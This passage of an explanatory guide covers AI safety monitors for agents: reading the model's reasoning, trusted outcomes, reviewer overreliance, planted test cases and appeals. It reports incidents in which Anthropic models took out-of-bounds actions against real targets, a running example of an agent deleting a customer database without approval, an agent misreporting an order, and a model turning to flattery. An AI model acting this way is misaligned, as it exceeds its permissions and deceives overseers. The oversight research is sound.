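These percentages come from one session each, and Anthropic gives no false alarm rates for comparable harmless sessions, so they don't measure how good either version of the offline monitor is. A cybersecurity exercise looks like an attack even when the model stays within its limits, so a monitor without the reasoning might flag half the actions in a harmless exercise too. The share of flagged actions also differs from the chance of catching an incident. The Mythos 5 session had nearly 1,900 actions, so 1% would be about 19 flags. Anthropic judged that the monitor would still probably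 have missed the incident, but a system that alerted a person after a few flags might have caught it.

An operator can run the monitor with and without the reasoning and review any session that either run flags. This would have caught both incidents, but it doubles the cost and leaves the operator to review the false alarms from both runs. Anthropic describes the two kinds of monitoring as complementary in its account of Claude Code.

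#### When investigators relied on the reasoning

Anthropic's investigators had also relied too heavily on the models' reasoning. In their first report, in July, they described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

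The later investigation changed the record and ran the model again, much like the faithfulness tests in the previous section. When the record just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package included signs of a real system, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%. Yet it continued its out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. If the belief that it was in a simulation had been driving those actions, doubts about that belief should have made them less common.

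But the belief did matter. When told outright in an added line that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic concluded that the model's reading of the evidence was biased toward continuing the task, but found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading.

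A monitor that writes "The environment was simulated" can ground that statement in a sentence from the case record, but that sentence is only the model's claim. An auditor should accept "The model wrote that the environment was simulated" and look for independent evidence that it was.

#### Leaving out other parts of the record

Claude Code's monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the monitor did worse on the test set of overreaching actions. Anthropic reports only the combined effect, so it's unclear which addition caused the decline. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest bad actions but blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

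Removing tool results can also hide evidence that the monitor needs. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. In the case of the deleted database, the monitor would read the cleanup script but might not read the reply showing that the database held customer data.

### Showing the monitor a trusted answer

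Case records often include an outcome that seems reliable, such as a correct final answer or a passed test. A monitor can use this outcome to find failures, but may then check the model's reasoning less closely. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this with 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

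Eight monitors judged the reasoning with and without a supplied answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. With it, balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. But the gain came from solutions that reached a wrong answer, where the monitors caught 30 percentage points more. On the 24 flawed solutions that reached the right answer, they caught 8 points fewer (95% interval from 20 fewer to 3 more), so there was no evidence that the supplied answer helped with those.

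A program that only compared the final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, well above the monitors' average, but it would miss all 24 flawed solutions with right answers.

The researchers then kept the solutions fixed and changed the answer that the prompt called correct. When they replaced it with the solution's own wrong answer, seven monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the flawed solutions. Their flag rate was also 39 points lower than when the prompt gave no answer. Being stronger did not protect monitors from this effect. Fable 5's flag rate fell from 83% without an answer to 19% with the false one.

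A false answer also led the monitors to give false explanations. When the monitors received a wrong answer alongside sound solutions, their flag rate rose by 58 points. In 165 of 199 new flags, the monitor placed the error in a reasoning step where the reference labels showed none.

The evidence about naturally flawed solutions is limited. There were only 24, and the error undermined the argument for the answer in just two. The others contained slips that the model repaired, mistaken side remarks or harmless miscalculations, which matter less than an unapproved deletion. The experiment with swapped answers provides stronger evidence because it kept the reasoning the same. Its false answers were deliberate, but bad reference answers also occur naturally, and the researchers judged the supplied answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely.

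An operator can have the monitor judge the record both before and after seeing the outcome, and keep both verdicts. When Yeadon and colleagues did this, the monitors changed their verdicts and flagged 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers that they had first passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed solutions with right answers that they had first passed. They also withdrew some correct flags after seeing that the answer was right, so the second verdict shouldn't overwrite the first. In the case of the deleted database, a report that the test environment is now tidy shows the monitor that the agent finished the job, but not whether it had permission to delete customer data.

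### What each choice gains and costs

The evidence for these choices comes from different models and tasks, so an operator should compare the options on labeled cases from the monitor's own task.

| Choice | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Cheap and repeatable; can catch more under a strict limit on false alarms | No reason to audit; often less accurate; a forced first word may not be the model's verdict |
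| Explanation before the verdict | Often more accurate; the stated reason can affect the decision | A wrong explanation can carry the verdict with it; confidence scores become extreme |
| Verdict, then explanation in the same call | Explanation supports the verdict more often | The request can change error rates; the explanation may be made up to fit |
| Explanation in a separate call | The request can't affect the verdict; explanations only where needed | An extra call; the explanation is a reconstruction |
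| Quoted evidence with each flag | Fewer misses on explicit violations; quotations are easy to check | More false alarms; little help when misbehavior is spread through the text |
| Monitor reads the model's reasoning | Can reveal harm that the actions don't show | The monitor may accept the model's mistaken account |
| Monitor reads only messages and actions | The model's account can't affect the verdict | Misses harm that only the reasoning or tool results reveal |
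| Monitor sees a trusted outcome | Catches far more cases with a wrong outcome | No sign of help with bad conduct behind a good outcome; a false outcome misleads it badly |
| Verdict before and after the outcome | Keeps the monitor's independent judgment on record | Two verdicts per case and a rule for when they differ |

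## How confident explanations mislead human reviewers

A monitor's explanation can sway the person who reviews its flags, much as a supplied answer can sway the monitor. The reviewer usually reads the verdict and the explanation before opening the case record, if they open it at all. Experts can be swayed too. Anthropic's own investigators gave too much weight to what a model said it believed.

A reviewer can trust a monitor too much or too little. *Overreliance* means accepting the monitor's output when it is wrong, such as upholding a flag on a deletion that the user ordered. *Underreliance* means rejecting the output when it is right, such as closing a correct flag on the deleted customer database, which leaves the agent free to delete more data. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have studied underreliance less, although it can do as much harm. A remedy that only makes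 reviewers more suspicious replaces overreliance with underreliance, so an auditor has to measure both.

### Why a reason persuades

A reviewer may accept a mistaken verdict because they agree with part of its explanation. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can carry out a sensible plan incorrectly. Similarly, someone reviewing a monitor's flag could agree that deleting customer data without approval is serious, and uphold the flag without checking whether the user had approved the deletion.

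Longer explanations also make an answer look more reliable. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports on 179 people who read explanations of three lengths and estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Their estimates rose with length, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time when the text gave only the model's confidence. Guessing would give 50%.

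An explanation can make checking an answer seem unnecessary. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictional AI assistant. When a wrong answer came with no explanation or sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. Adding an explanation cut this to 28%. People rated the justifications for wrong and right answers almost the same (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7), so how good an explanation seemed did not help them find the mistakes.

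A reviewer who already knows the verdict may also look for evidence that supports it and stop once they find some. The evidence for this is less direct. In research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for every criterion they thought of. Others confirmed that the arithmetic was right, or that a screenshot matched the text, but missed an error elsewhere.

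### Early experiments on right and wrong advice

By 2020, many studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In most of them, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so accepting its advice more often would have made people more accurate even if the explanations didn't help anyone spot its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which the AI and people did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions.

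On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did about 5% better with an explanation of its answer than with only its confidence. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

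Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, then looked at convincing explanations for wrong verdicts. Eighty people each judged 20 claims from a collection that its writers had designed to fool readers. ChatGPT reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The researchers divided people into five groups of 16, and each group saw different material:

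| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than if they had guessed. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones didn't make them pause.

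Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations, taking about one minute per claim, and 73% of the time with passages, taking about two and a half minutes. Whether explanations are the better choice depends on how often the AI is right. The figures in the table imply that explanations produce more correct decisions than passages only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time.

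The monitor in the running example is right on 18% of its flags. If its reviewers behaved like these fact-checkers, they would judge about 45% of flags correctly with explanations and 59% with the evidence alone. The actual rates could differ, because checking facts against Wikipedia is different from reviewing an agent's session. But these estimates give operators a reason not to assume that a display that works for a mostly correct assistant will also work for a monitor that raises many false alarms.

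### False reasons and clickable sources

A wrong verdict can mislead people even without an explanation, so an experiment has to measure the two effects separately. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could change their rating. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

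A confabulated explanation can look the same to a reviewer as a deliberately deceptive one, so the result is relevant even when nobody intends the monitor to deceive. Knowing the subject didn't clearly protect people. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were more inclined to believe false headlines when the AI gave a false explanation, although self-ratings may not reflect actual knowledge.

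The paper also reports that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. An honest explanation often agrees with what a person already thinks, which leaves less room for the rating to move, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that falsehoods are more persuasive.

Kim and colleagues tested explanations together with links to sources. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong:

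| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5, so overall accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, even though overreliance also rose. Links alone led to higher accuracy, 52.6%, because they increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

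Kim and colleagues recorded that 189 of the 308 participants didn't open any of the links, and some participants wrote that having sources at all made an answer more credible. A monitor that cites the case record could likewise gain trust from citations nobody opens. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

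People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that work out to about half. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so something else about those three questions could have contributed to the difference.

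### Does easier checking reduce overreliance?

Explanations don't always cause overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which they reduced it. In their account, people weigh the effort of engaging with a task and its explanation against the benefit, and rely on the AI when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. They tested this by having people work with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze, while varying the effort required and the benefit. Mazes suit the account because tracing a marked route takes much less effort than finding one.

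*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

This explains several of the results. Anyone who reads the two population figures can see that the claim about Brazil is wrong. In the headline experiment, people had no source to check an explanation's facts against, but they could notice when its argument didn't support its verdict. They believed false headlines 0.35 points less after reading explanations with this fault than after reading logically valid ones. But the difference wasn't significant for true headlines, so being able to spot bad logic didn't always help.

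Other results don't fit as well. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who saw both passages and an explanation could check one against the other, and they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only the passages. With 16 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance, but adding the explanation brought no visible benefit.

#### Links to the exact place in the record

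Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make agents' work easier to check. In one study, 12 people caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so some of the difference may come from how hard the tasks were.

The researchers then built a display around the list and tested it on 12 other people. Each requirement or assumption linked to the passage or screenshot that supported it, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Each person judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with an ordinary log of steps. Half the answers were wrong.

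| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The first two rows follow from the averages in the paper. The links made review faster but didn't help people catch more errors. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than those who accepted a right one. With the new display that difference disappeared, so an operator could no longer use a reviewer's low confidence to find cases that need a second look. The samples are small, and the size of each effect is very uncertain.

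The symbols may have contributed to the false confidence. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green check mark. An operator could avoid this by having a program or a second reader check each claim before marking it as confirmed.

Links also lead reviewers only to what the explanation mentions. Suppose a monitor writes that the user hadn't approved deleting the customer database, and links to the user's request for a tidy-up. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that the request doesn't mention the database. But the user may have approved the deletion ten messages later, and the reviewer would have to search all the user's messages to find out. The link makes reviewers feel they have checked the claim even if they haven't done that search.

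Easier checking therefore seems to help when the check can reveal the actual error. This hypothesis fits the results better than the simpler one that easier checking always helps, but it is also easier to adjust after the fact. If researchers call an explanation verifiable only after they know it helped, no result could count against the hypothesis. An auditor can avoid this by timing people as they check individual claims and recording how often they find the errors, then predicting which explanations will reduce overreliance.

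### Measuring reliance in a team of reviewers

Results from fact-checkers and shoppers for museum tickets may not carry over to a company's own reviewers, so the auditor should test them directly. Suppose the auditor has 200 flagged cases with reliable labels, of which 100 are violations and 100 are false alarms. Three groups of reviewers judge them. The auditor rotates the material so that every case appears once with the record alone, once with the monitor's verdict added, and once with both its verdict and explanation. No reviewer sees the same case twice. Here are some invented results:

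| What reviewers saw | Violations judged bad | False alarms judged bad | Correct decisions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 70% | 22% | 74% |
| Record and verdict | 76% | 30% | 73% |
| Record, verdict and explanation | 88% | 45% | 71.5% |

The first row is a baseline, because a reviewer who misjudges a harmless case without seeing the verdict isn't relying on the monitor. Adding the verdict raises wrong acceptances by 8 percentage points, and adding the explanation raises them by another 15. The explanation also raises right acceptances by 12 points, and reporting only that increase would make the explanation look like a clear success.

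In the test, the share of correct decisions hardly changes with what reviewers see, because half the flags are right. In the running example, with 450 correct flags and 1,990 false alarms a day, reviewers would decide 77% of flags correctly from the record alone, 71% with the verdict, and 61% with the verdict and explanation. Adding the explanation to the verdict would lead them to uphold 54 more correct flags and about 299 more false alarms each day.

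The extra false alarms matter more if upholding a flag suspends the user's account. The operator can weigh them against missed violations, as it would when choosing a threshold.

The estimates also need error ranges. With 100 cases in each group, the 95% interval for the 15-point rise runs from about 2 to 28 points, and for the 12-point rise from about 1 to 23. The auditor can be fairly sure that explanations made reviewers accept more flags of both kinds, but can't tell whether reviewers got better or worse at telling the two kinds apart. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each reviewer judges many cases.

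A test that includes only flagged cases doesn't measure how reviewers handle cases the monitor passed. If reviewers also read a sample of passed cases, the auditor should run the same comparison on those. For these cases, overreliance means accepting a pass on a real violation.

### Showing the evidence first

One remedy is to show reviewers the relevant parts of the record and hide the verdict until they have read them. The closest evidence comes from the fact-checkers who saw Wikipedia passages without ChatGPT's verdict. When ChatGPT was wrong, they did better than people who saw its explanation, but they did worse when it was right. They also took an extra minute and a half per claim, which would add about 62 hours of review a day for the 2,440 flags in the running example. Si and colleagues didn't test showing the passages first and the explanation afterward, so the effect of the order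 is unknown.

People are more likely to read evidence if it is already on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents of evidence in the same window as an AI's verdict on a claim. Each of 208 people judged eight claims, choosing either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. All but three opened at least some of the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

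Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Written explanations made no significant difference to either figure. Easy access to the evidence may explain why this result goes against the earlier pattern, but every participant had that access, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. Explanations did reduce how much people read, with participants opening all the evidence 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one.

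Reviewers also need evidence from outside the account they are reviewing. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant believed an agent's log that said it had added three items to a food order, but the cart held only two. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a more extreme case from work by Wang and Wang (2026). People gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its visible output, and the agent didn't fully complete a single task. Many different faults inside a program can produce the same output, so reviewers couldn't tell the agent what to fix. A reviewer of the deleted database would need the database's reply to the command, not just the agent's report that it had tidied up.

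### Asking for a judgment before the monitor's

An operator can go further and make reviewers record their own verdict before they see the monitor's. Researchers call such designs *cognitive forcing* because they make people think about a case before they can accept the AI's advice. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on choosing healthy food, in which limiting people's access to the AI's recommendations significantly reduced overreliance. People found these designs more demanding, so busy reviewers might resist them.

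A false explanation can still mislead people who have already made their own judgment. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, everyone rated the headline before seeing the AI's response, and false explanations still moved their ratings. Recording the first judgment is useful, though, because the auditor can then count how often reviewers change a right decision to a wrong one after reading the monitor's explanation, and how often they do the reverse. If a reviewer changes 12 right decisions to wrong ones and 5 wrong decisions to right ones, the explanations did more harm than good, even if the reviewer found them helpful.

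Some participants in the agent studies wanted to question the agent about its reasons, which carries its own risk. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports on a Harvard study in which professionals from Boston Consulting Group challenged mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model's replies relied on persuasion, including flattery. A reviewer who disputes a claim about the deleted database should therefore settle it by checking the record rather than arguing with the monitor.

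Another option is to give reviewers smaller questions and never show them the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose well above the unassisted level on the 46 questions the model had got right, but didn't improve meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong. When people answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers, their accuracy stayed close to the unassisted level on both sets.

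### Showing doubt and the opposing case

A visible confidence score can help people decide which flags to examine closely. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people and the AI together did better than either alone when people saw the AI's confidence without an explanation. But people respond to the score whether or not it is informative. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, people used 63% of the AI's high-certainty verdicts and 47% of its low-certainty ones. The researchers chose claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels, so using the score couldn't improve anyone's decisions. An operator should show reviewers a score only after checking that it separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

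Wording has a similar effect. Steyvers and colleagues compared explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am sure". They then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With those responses, people were better at estimating the model's accuracy and at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing responses, so nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording always matched its confidence.

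Even with matched wording, people didn't answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because most lacked the knowledge to do so. Across the experiments, when they replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

An operator can also show reviewers the argument against the verdict. In the fact-checking experiment, seeing arguments for both sides made people more accurate on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong and less accurate on the claims it had got right. Language models can write a convincing case for a false claim, so people had to judge between two plausible arguments. Because most flags in the running example are false alarms, the gain in accuracy could outweigh the loss.

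Bansal and colleagues tried to get the benefit with fewer drawbacks by showing the opposing case only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Some of the AI's mistakes came with high confidence, and on the doubtful cases people still had to find the right answer themselves.

### Planting false explanations

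If reviewers uphold nearly every flag, an operator can't tell from this alone whether the monitor is very accurate or the reviewers aren't checking. Adding cases with known answers to the queue can separate the two. The experiments described so far scored people on whether they accepted a verdict, so they don't show how often people accept a false reason for a right one. An operator can measure that by asking reviewers for two decisions, one about the flag and one about the explanation:

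| What happened | Planted explanation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the database without approval. | "The agent deleted the database without approval." | Uphold the flag and accept the reason |
| The agent deleted the database without approval. | "The agent was stealing passwords." | Uphold the flag and reject the reason |
| The user ordered the deletion. | "The agent deleted the database without approval." | Close the flag and reject the reason |
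| The user ordered the deletion. | "The agent deleted a production database." | Close the flag, although the stated fact is true |

The cases with a true reason reveal reviewers who reject everything, as they do in tests of monitors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a similar mix to study people who decide what an agent may do. Each participant encounters 18 actions, of which 11 are necessary for the task and 7 go beyond what the agent should do. An auditor can therefore measure both how much overreach a person allows and how much useful work they block.

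The planted explanations should resemble the monitor's real mistakes in length, tone and subject. Reviewers would easily catch an obviously silly reason, which would make them look more careful than they are. The auditor can take false explanations from earlier audits, or change one claim in a true explanation, and have a second person confirm that the record contradicts the false claim. The test also needs a safeguard so that nobody resets real passwords or suspends a real user over an invented theft.

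Suppose a team plants 40 cases in which the monitor's flag is right but its stated reason is false, and reviewers accept the false reason in 10 of them. The acceptance rate is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from 14% to 40%, so the team would need far more cases to compare individual reviewers. The measured rate may also be too low if reviewers know they are being tested, because they will probably check more carefully than usual. Spreading a small number of planted cases over several months would give a more realistic estimate.

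Planting test cases among the flags may improve reviewing as well as measure it, although the evidence is indirect. Axios reports that a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't check AI-generated content found the main cause was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. To test whether planted cases change this, an operator could give them to half the reviewers, then compare how many errors each half catches in a later set of ordinary flags with known labels.

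## Running a review process with separate checks

Reviewers who judge a flag and its reason separately produce two sets of results. The rest of the process has to keep them apart, and this order of work does so:

1. The monitor scores the case without explaining itself.
2. A program corrects the score for calibration and uses it to pass the action, hold it or block it.
3. For each flag, a separate call asks the monitor for an explanation, and the claim-by-claim check compares it with the case record.
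4. The program releases only the claims that pass, each with the passage that supports it.
5. A reviewer decides from the record whether a violation took place, then reads the monitor's verdict and the released claims.
6. The reviewer records whether the verdict was right and, in a separate field, what was wrong with the explanation.
7. Engineers repair the two kinds of error separately.

The program may have only seconds to stop a database deletion, so it acts on the score before anyone has tested the explanation. Holding the deletion does little harm if the flag is wrong. Suspending the user's account is harder to undo, so it should wait for the reviewer. Resetting passwords makes sense only if the stated reason is true, so it should wait for the claim check.

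Releasing only the claims that pass can make an explanation less faithful to why the monitor raised the flag. Suppose the program removes a false claim about copied passwords. The remaining text may be true and justify the flag, but the monitor may have raised it because of the imagined theft. The operator should present the released text as "facts the record supports" instead of "why the monitor flagged this", and keep the original for the auditor. Otherwise the monitor will look more accurate than it is.

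### When the verdict and the reason come apart

The *main reason* for a flag is the claim that names the violation. If that claim is false but the reviewer finds a real violation in the record, the flag stays in place. The reviewer writes a new reason and sends it to everyone who received the old one, since the security team may already be looking for a password thief.

A reviewer who knows that the monitor flagged a case may search until something looks like a violation. Any new reason the reviewer finds should therefore go through the same claim check as the monitor's reason. If no reason passes, the reviewer closes the flag and records both the mistaken verdict and the mistaken explanation.

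A true reason can also fail to justify the verdict. "The agent deleted a production database" may be accurate, but under the rule used earlier, a deletion is a violation only if the agent hadn't created the data and the user hadn't named it for deletion. The explanation covers neither condition, so the reviewer has to check both. If both hold, the flag stands and the reviewer adds them to the explanation. If the user had named the database, the flag was wrong. The policy may not settle the matter, for example when the user wrote "get rid of anything we don't need". Changing the monitor can't resolve this, so the policy's owners have to decide what counts as naming data.

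| What the reviewer finds | What happens to the case | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right flag, false main reason | The flag stands with a new reason | How the monitor reads the record or reports its reasons |
| Right flag, true but incomplete reason | The flag stands with a complete reason | The instructions for explanations, so that they cover every condition in the rule |
| Wrong flag, false main reason | The action goes ahead | How the monitor reads the record |
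| Wrong flag, true reason that doesn't justify it | The action goes ahead | The wording of the policy, or how the monitor applies it |
| Missed violation | The team deals with the harm | The threshold, or the monitor's training on that kind of case |

Unfaithful explanations aren't in the table because a reviewer can't recognize one from a single case. An auditor has to test for them by editing records and rerunning the monitor, and should log the results for each monitor version.

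If an explanation's claims are all true and together meet every condition in the rule, the flag must be correct. Every false alarm therefore comes with an explanation that contains a false claim or doesn't justify the flag. A perfect check for both problems would catch every false alarm, but real checks miss some. The operator also can't discard every flag whose explanation fails the check, because some of those flags are correct.

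### The 180 cases that a threshold can't repair

Suppose that in the running example of 100,000 actions a day, the monitor gives a false main reason for 40% of its 450 correct flags. Then in 180 cases a day, it catches a real violation but describes a different one.

The verdict counts don't include errors in the monitor's explanations, and moving the threshold doesn't fix them. The higher threshold considered earlier would leave 400 correct flags. If 40% of those still had a false main reason, that would be 160 cases, which is 20 fewer than before only because the monitor would miss 50 more violations.

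An auditor can combine the two error records at the end. Of the 2,440 daily flags, 270 (11%) are correct and also name the right violation, compared with a precision of 18% when explanations are ignored. Those 270 flags cover 54% of the 500 bad actions. But an auditor who kept only these combined figures couldn't tell whether a drop came from worse verdicts or worse explanations.

To estimate the 40%, the auditor can check a random sample of correct flags. The sample needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus *e* is about:

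*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

With *p* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.05, *n* is about 370. At ten minutes per check, the estimate takes about 62 hours. The auditor could spread the sample over several weeks, which would also keep one unusual day from dominating it. Separate estimates for deletions and for suspicious emails would need about 370 flags each.

The sample has to come from flags known to be correct. Reviewers uphold some false alarms, so a second person should confirm the violation before the auditor counts the explanation. An auditor who sampled from all flags would need about 2,000 to get 370 correct ones.

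### Finding the misses

The 50 daily misses are much harder to sample, because a random 1,000 of the 97,560 passed actions would contain only about 0.5 misses on average. To expect ten misses, reviewers would have to read about 19,500 passed actions, which would take more than 1,600 hours at five minutes each. Even ten misses would give only a rough estimate.

Planted test cases avoid this problem because the operator already knows they are violations. About 140 of them are enough to estimate a 10% miss rate to within roughly five points. They should look like ordinary records and match the mix of violations the operator expects, or the estimate won't apply to real traffic.

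The same cases can test whether the monitor's explanations give the known cause. The results for verdicts and explanations still belong in separate records, because a monitor can correctly flag a case but give the wrong cause.

Planted cases test the monitor only on violations that someone thought to plant, so some passed actions are still worth reading to discover new kinds. The operator can find more by choosing passes that scored just below the threshold. If half the daily misses were among the 1,000 highest-scoring passes, reading those would turn up 25 misses, compared with an average of 0.5 from a random sample. This wouldn't find violations that the monitor rates as completely harmless, such as the extra-orders trick that Gemini never flagged.

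### What to tell the person who was flagged

When a company suspends a user's account and gives a false reason, the user has to answer that reason. If the notice says that the user's agent stole passwords, the user will collect evidence that it didn't. They may prove this and still lose the appeal, because the agent did delete the database and nobody asked them about the deletion.

Refuting the stated reason is still some evidence in the user's favor. Suppose three-quarters of the false alarms also carry a false main reason. About 1,670 flags a day would then have a false main reason, and 180 of those flags would be correct. A refutation would lower the chance that the flag is right from 18% to about 11%. An operator would dismiss up to 180 real violations a day by closing every refuted case, but would punish many innocent users by ignoring refutations.

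An appeal has to settle whether the stated reason is true and whether the record shows a violation. Someone who hasn't seen the monitor's verdict should answer the second question. If that reviewer finds a different violation, the user needs a new notice and a chance to reply to it.

#### Writers flagged by AI detectors

Some people get a verdict with no reason. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes how Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several AI detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote all of it herself.

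McGraw didn't know what had triggered the detectors, but she stopped using em dashes and now leaves out some commas. These changes may not help. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece, so a single dash or word doesn't necessarily decide the result.

The client later told NPR that the detectors' results were not the deciding factor and that she chose another writer for experience and fit. If so, McGraw could have proved that she wrote the sample and still not got the job. McGraw believes she lost the work because of the flag, and the published account does not show which of them is right.

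Even a true and faithful reason may not support a verdict. In 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector rated a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Callison-Burch explained that many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, and that text from the model's training data scores as unusually predictable. If that happened here, "a language model rates this passage as very predictable" would accurately explain the verdict. But it would not be evidence that a machine wrote the passage, because Shane's book may have been in the model's training data.

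NPR also reports on a June 2026 study of four detectors and 160 academic papers. Pangram, the most consistently accurate detector, identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI writing, and in 37 of 40 that a person had rewritten from AI text. A writer who disputes a flag needs the false alarm rate and the base rate of AI use among submissions as well as these catch rates. Agreement between several detectors, as in McGraw's case, adds less evidence than it appears to if they all react to the same habits of style.

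Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, doesn't use detectors to screen manuscripts but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. He told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." Rejecting without accusing limits the damage from a wrong verdict, since the editor claims nothing about the author. But a rejection with no stated reason gives the author nothing to contest, so this approach suits decisions an editor could make for any reason better than it suits account suspensions.

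#### True reasons that don't help

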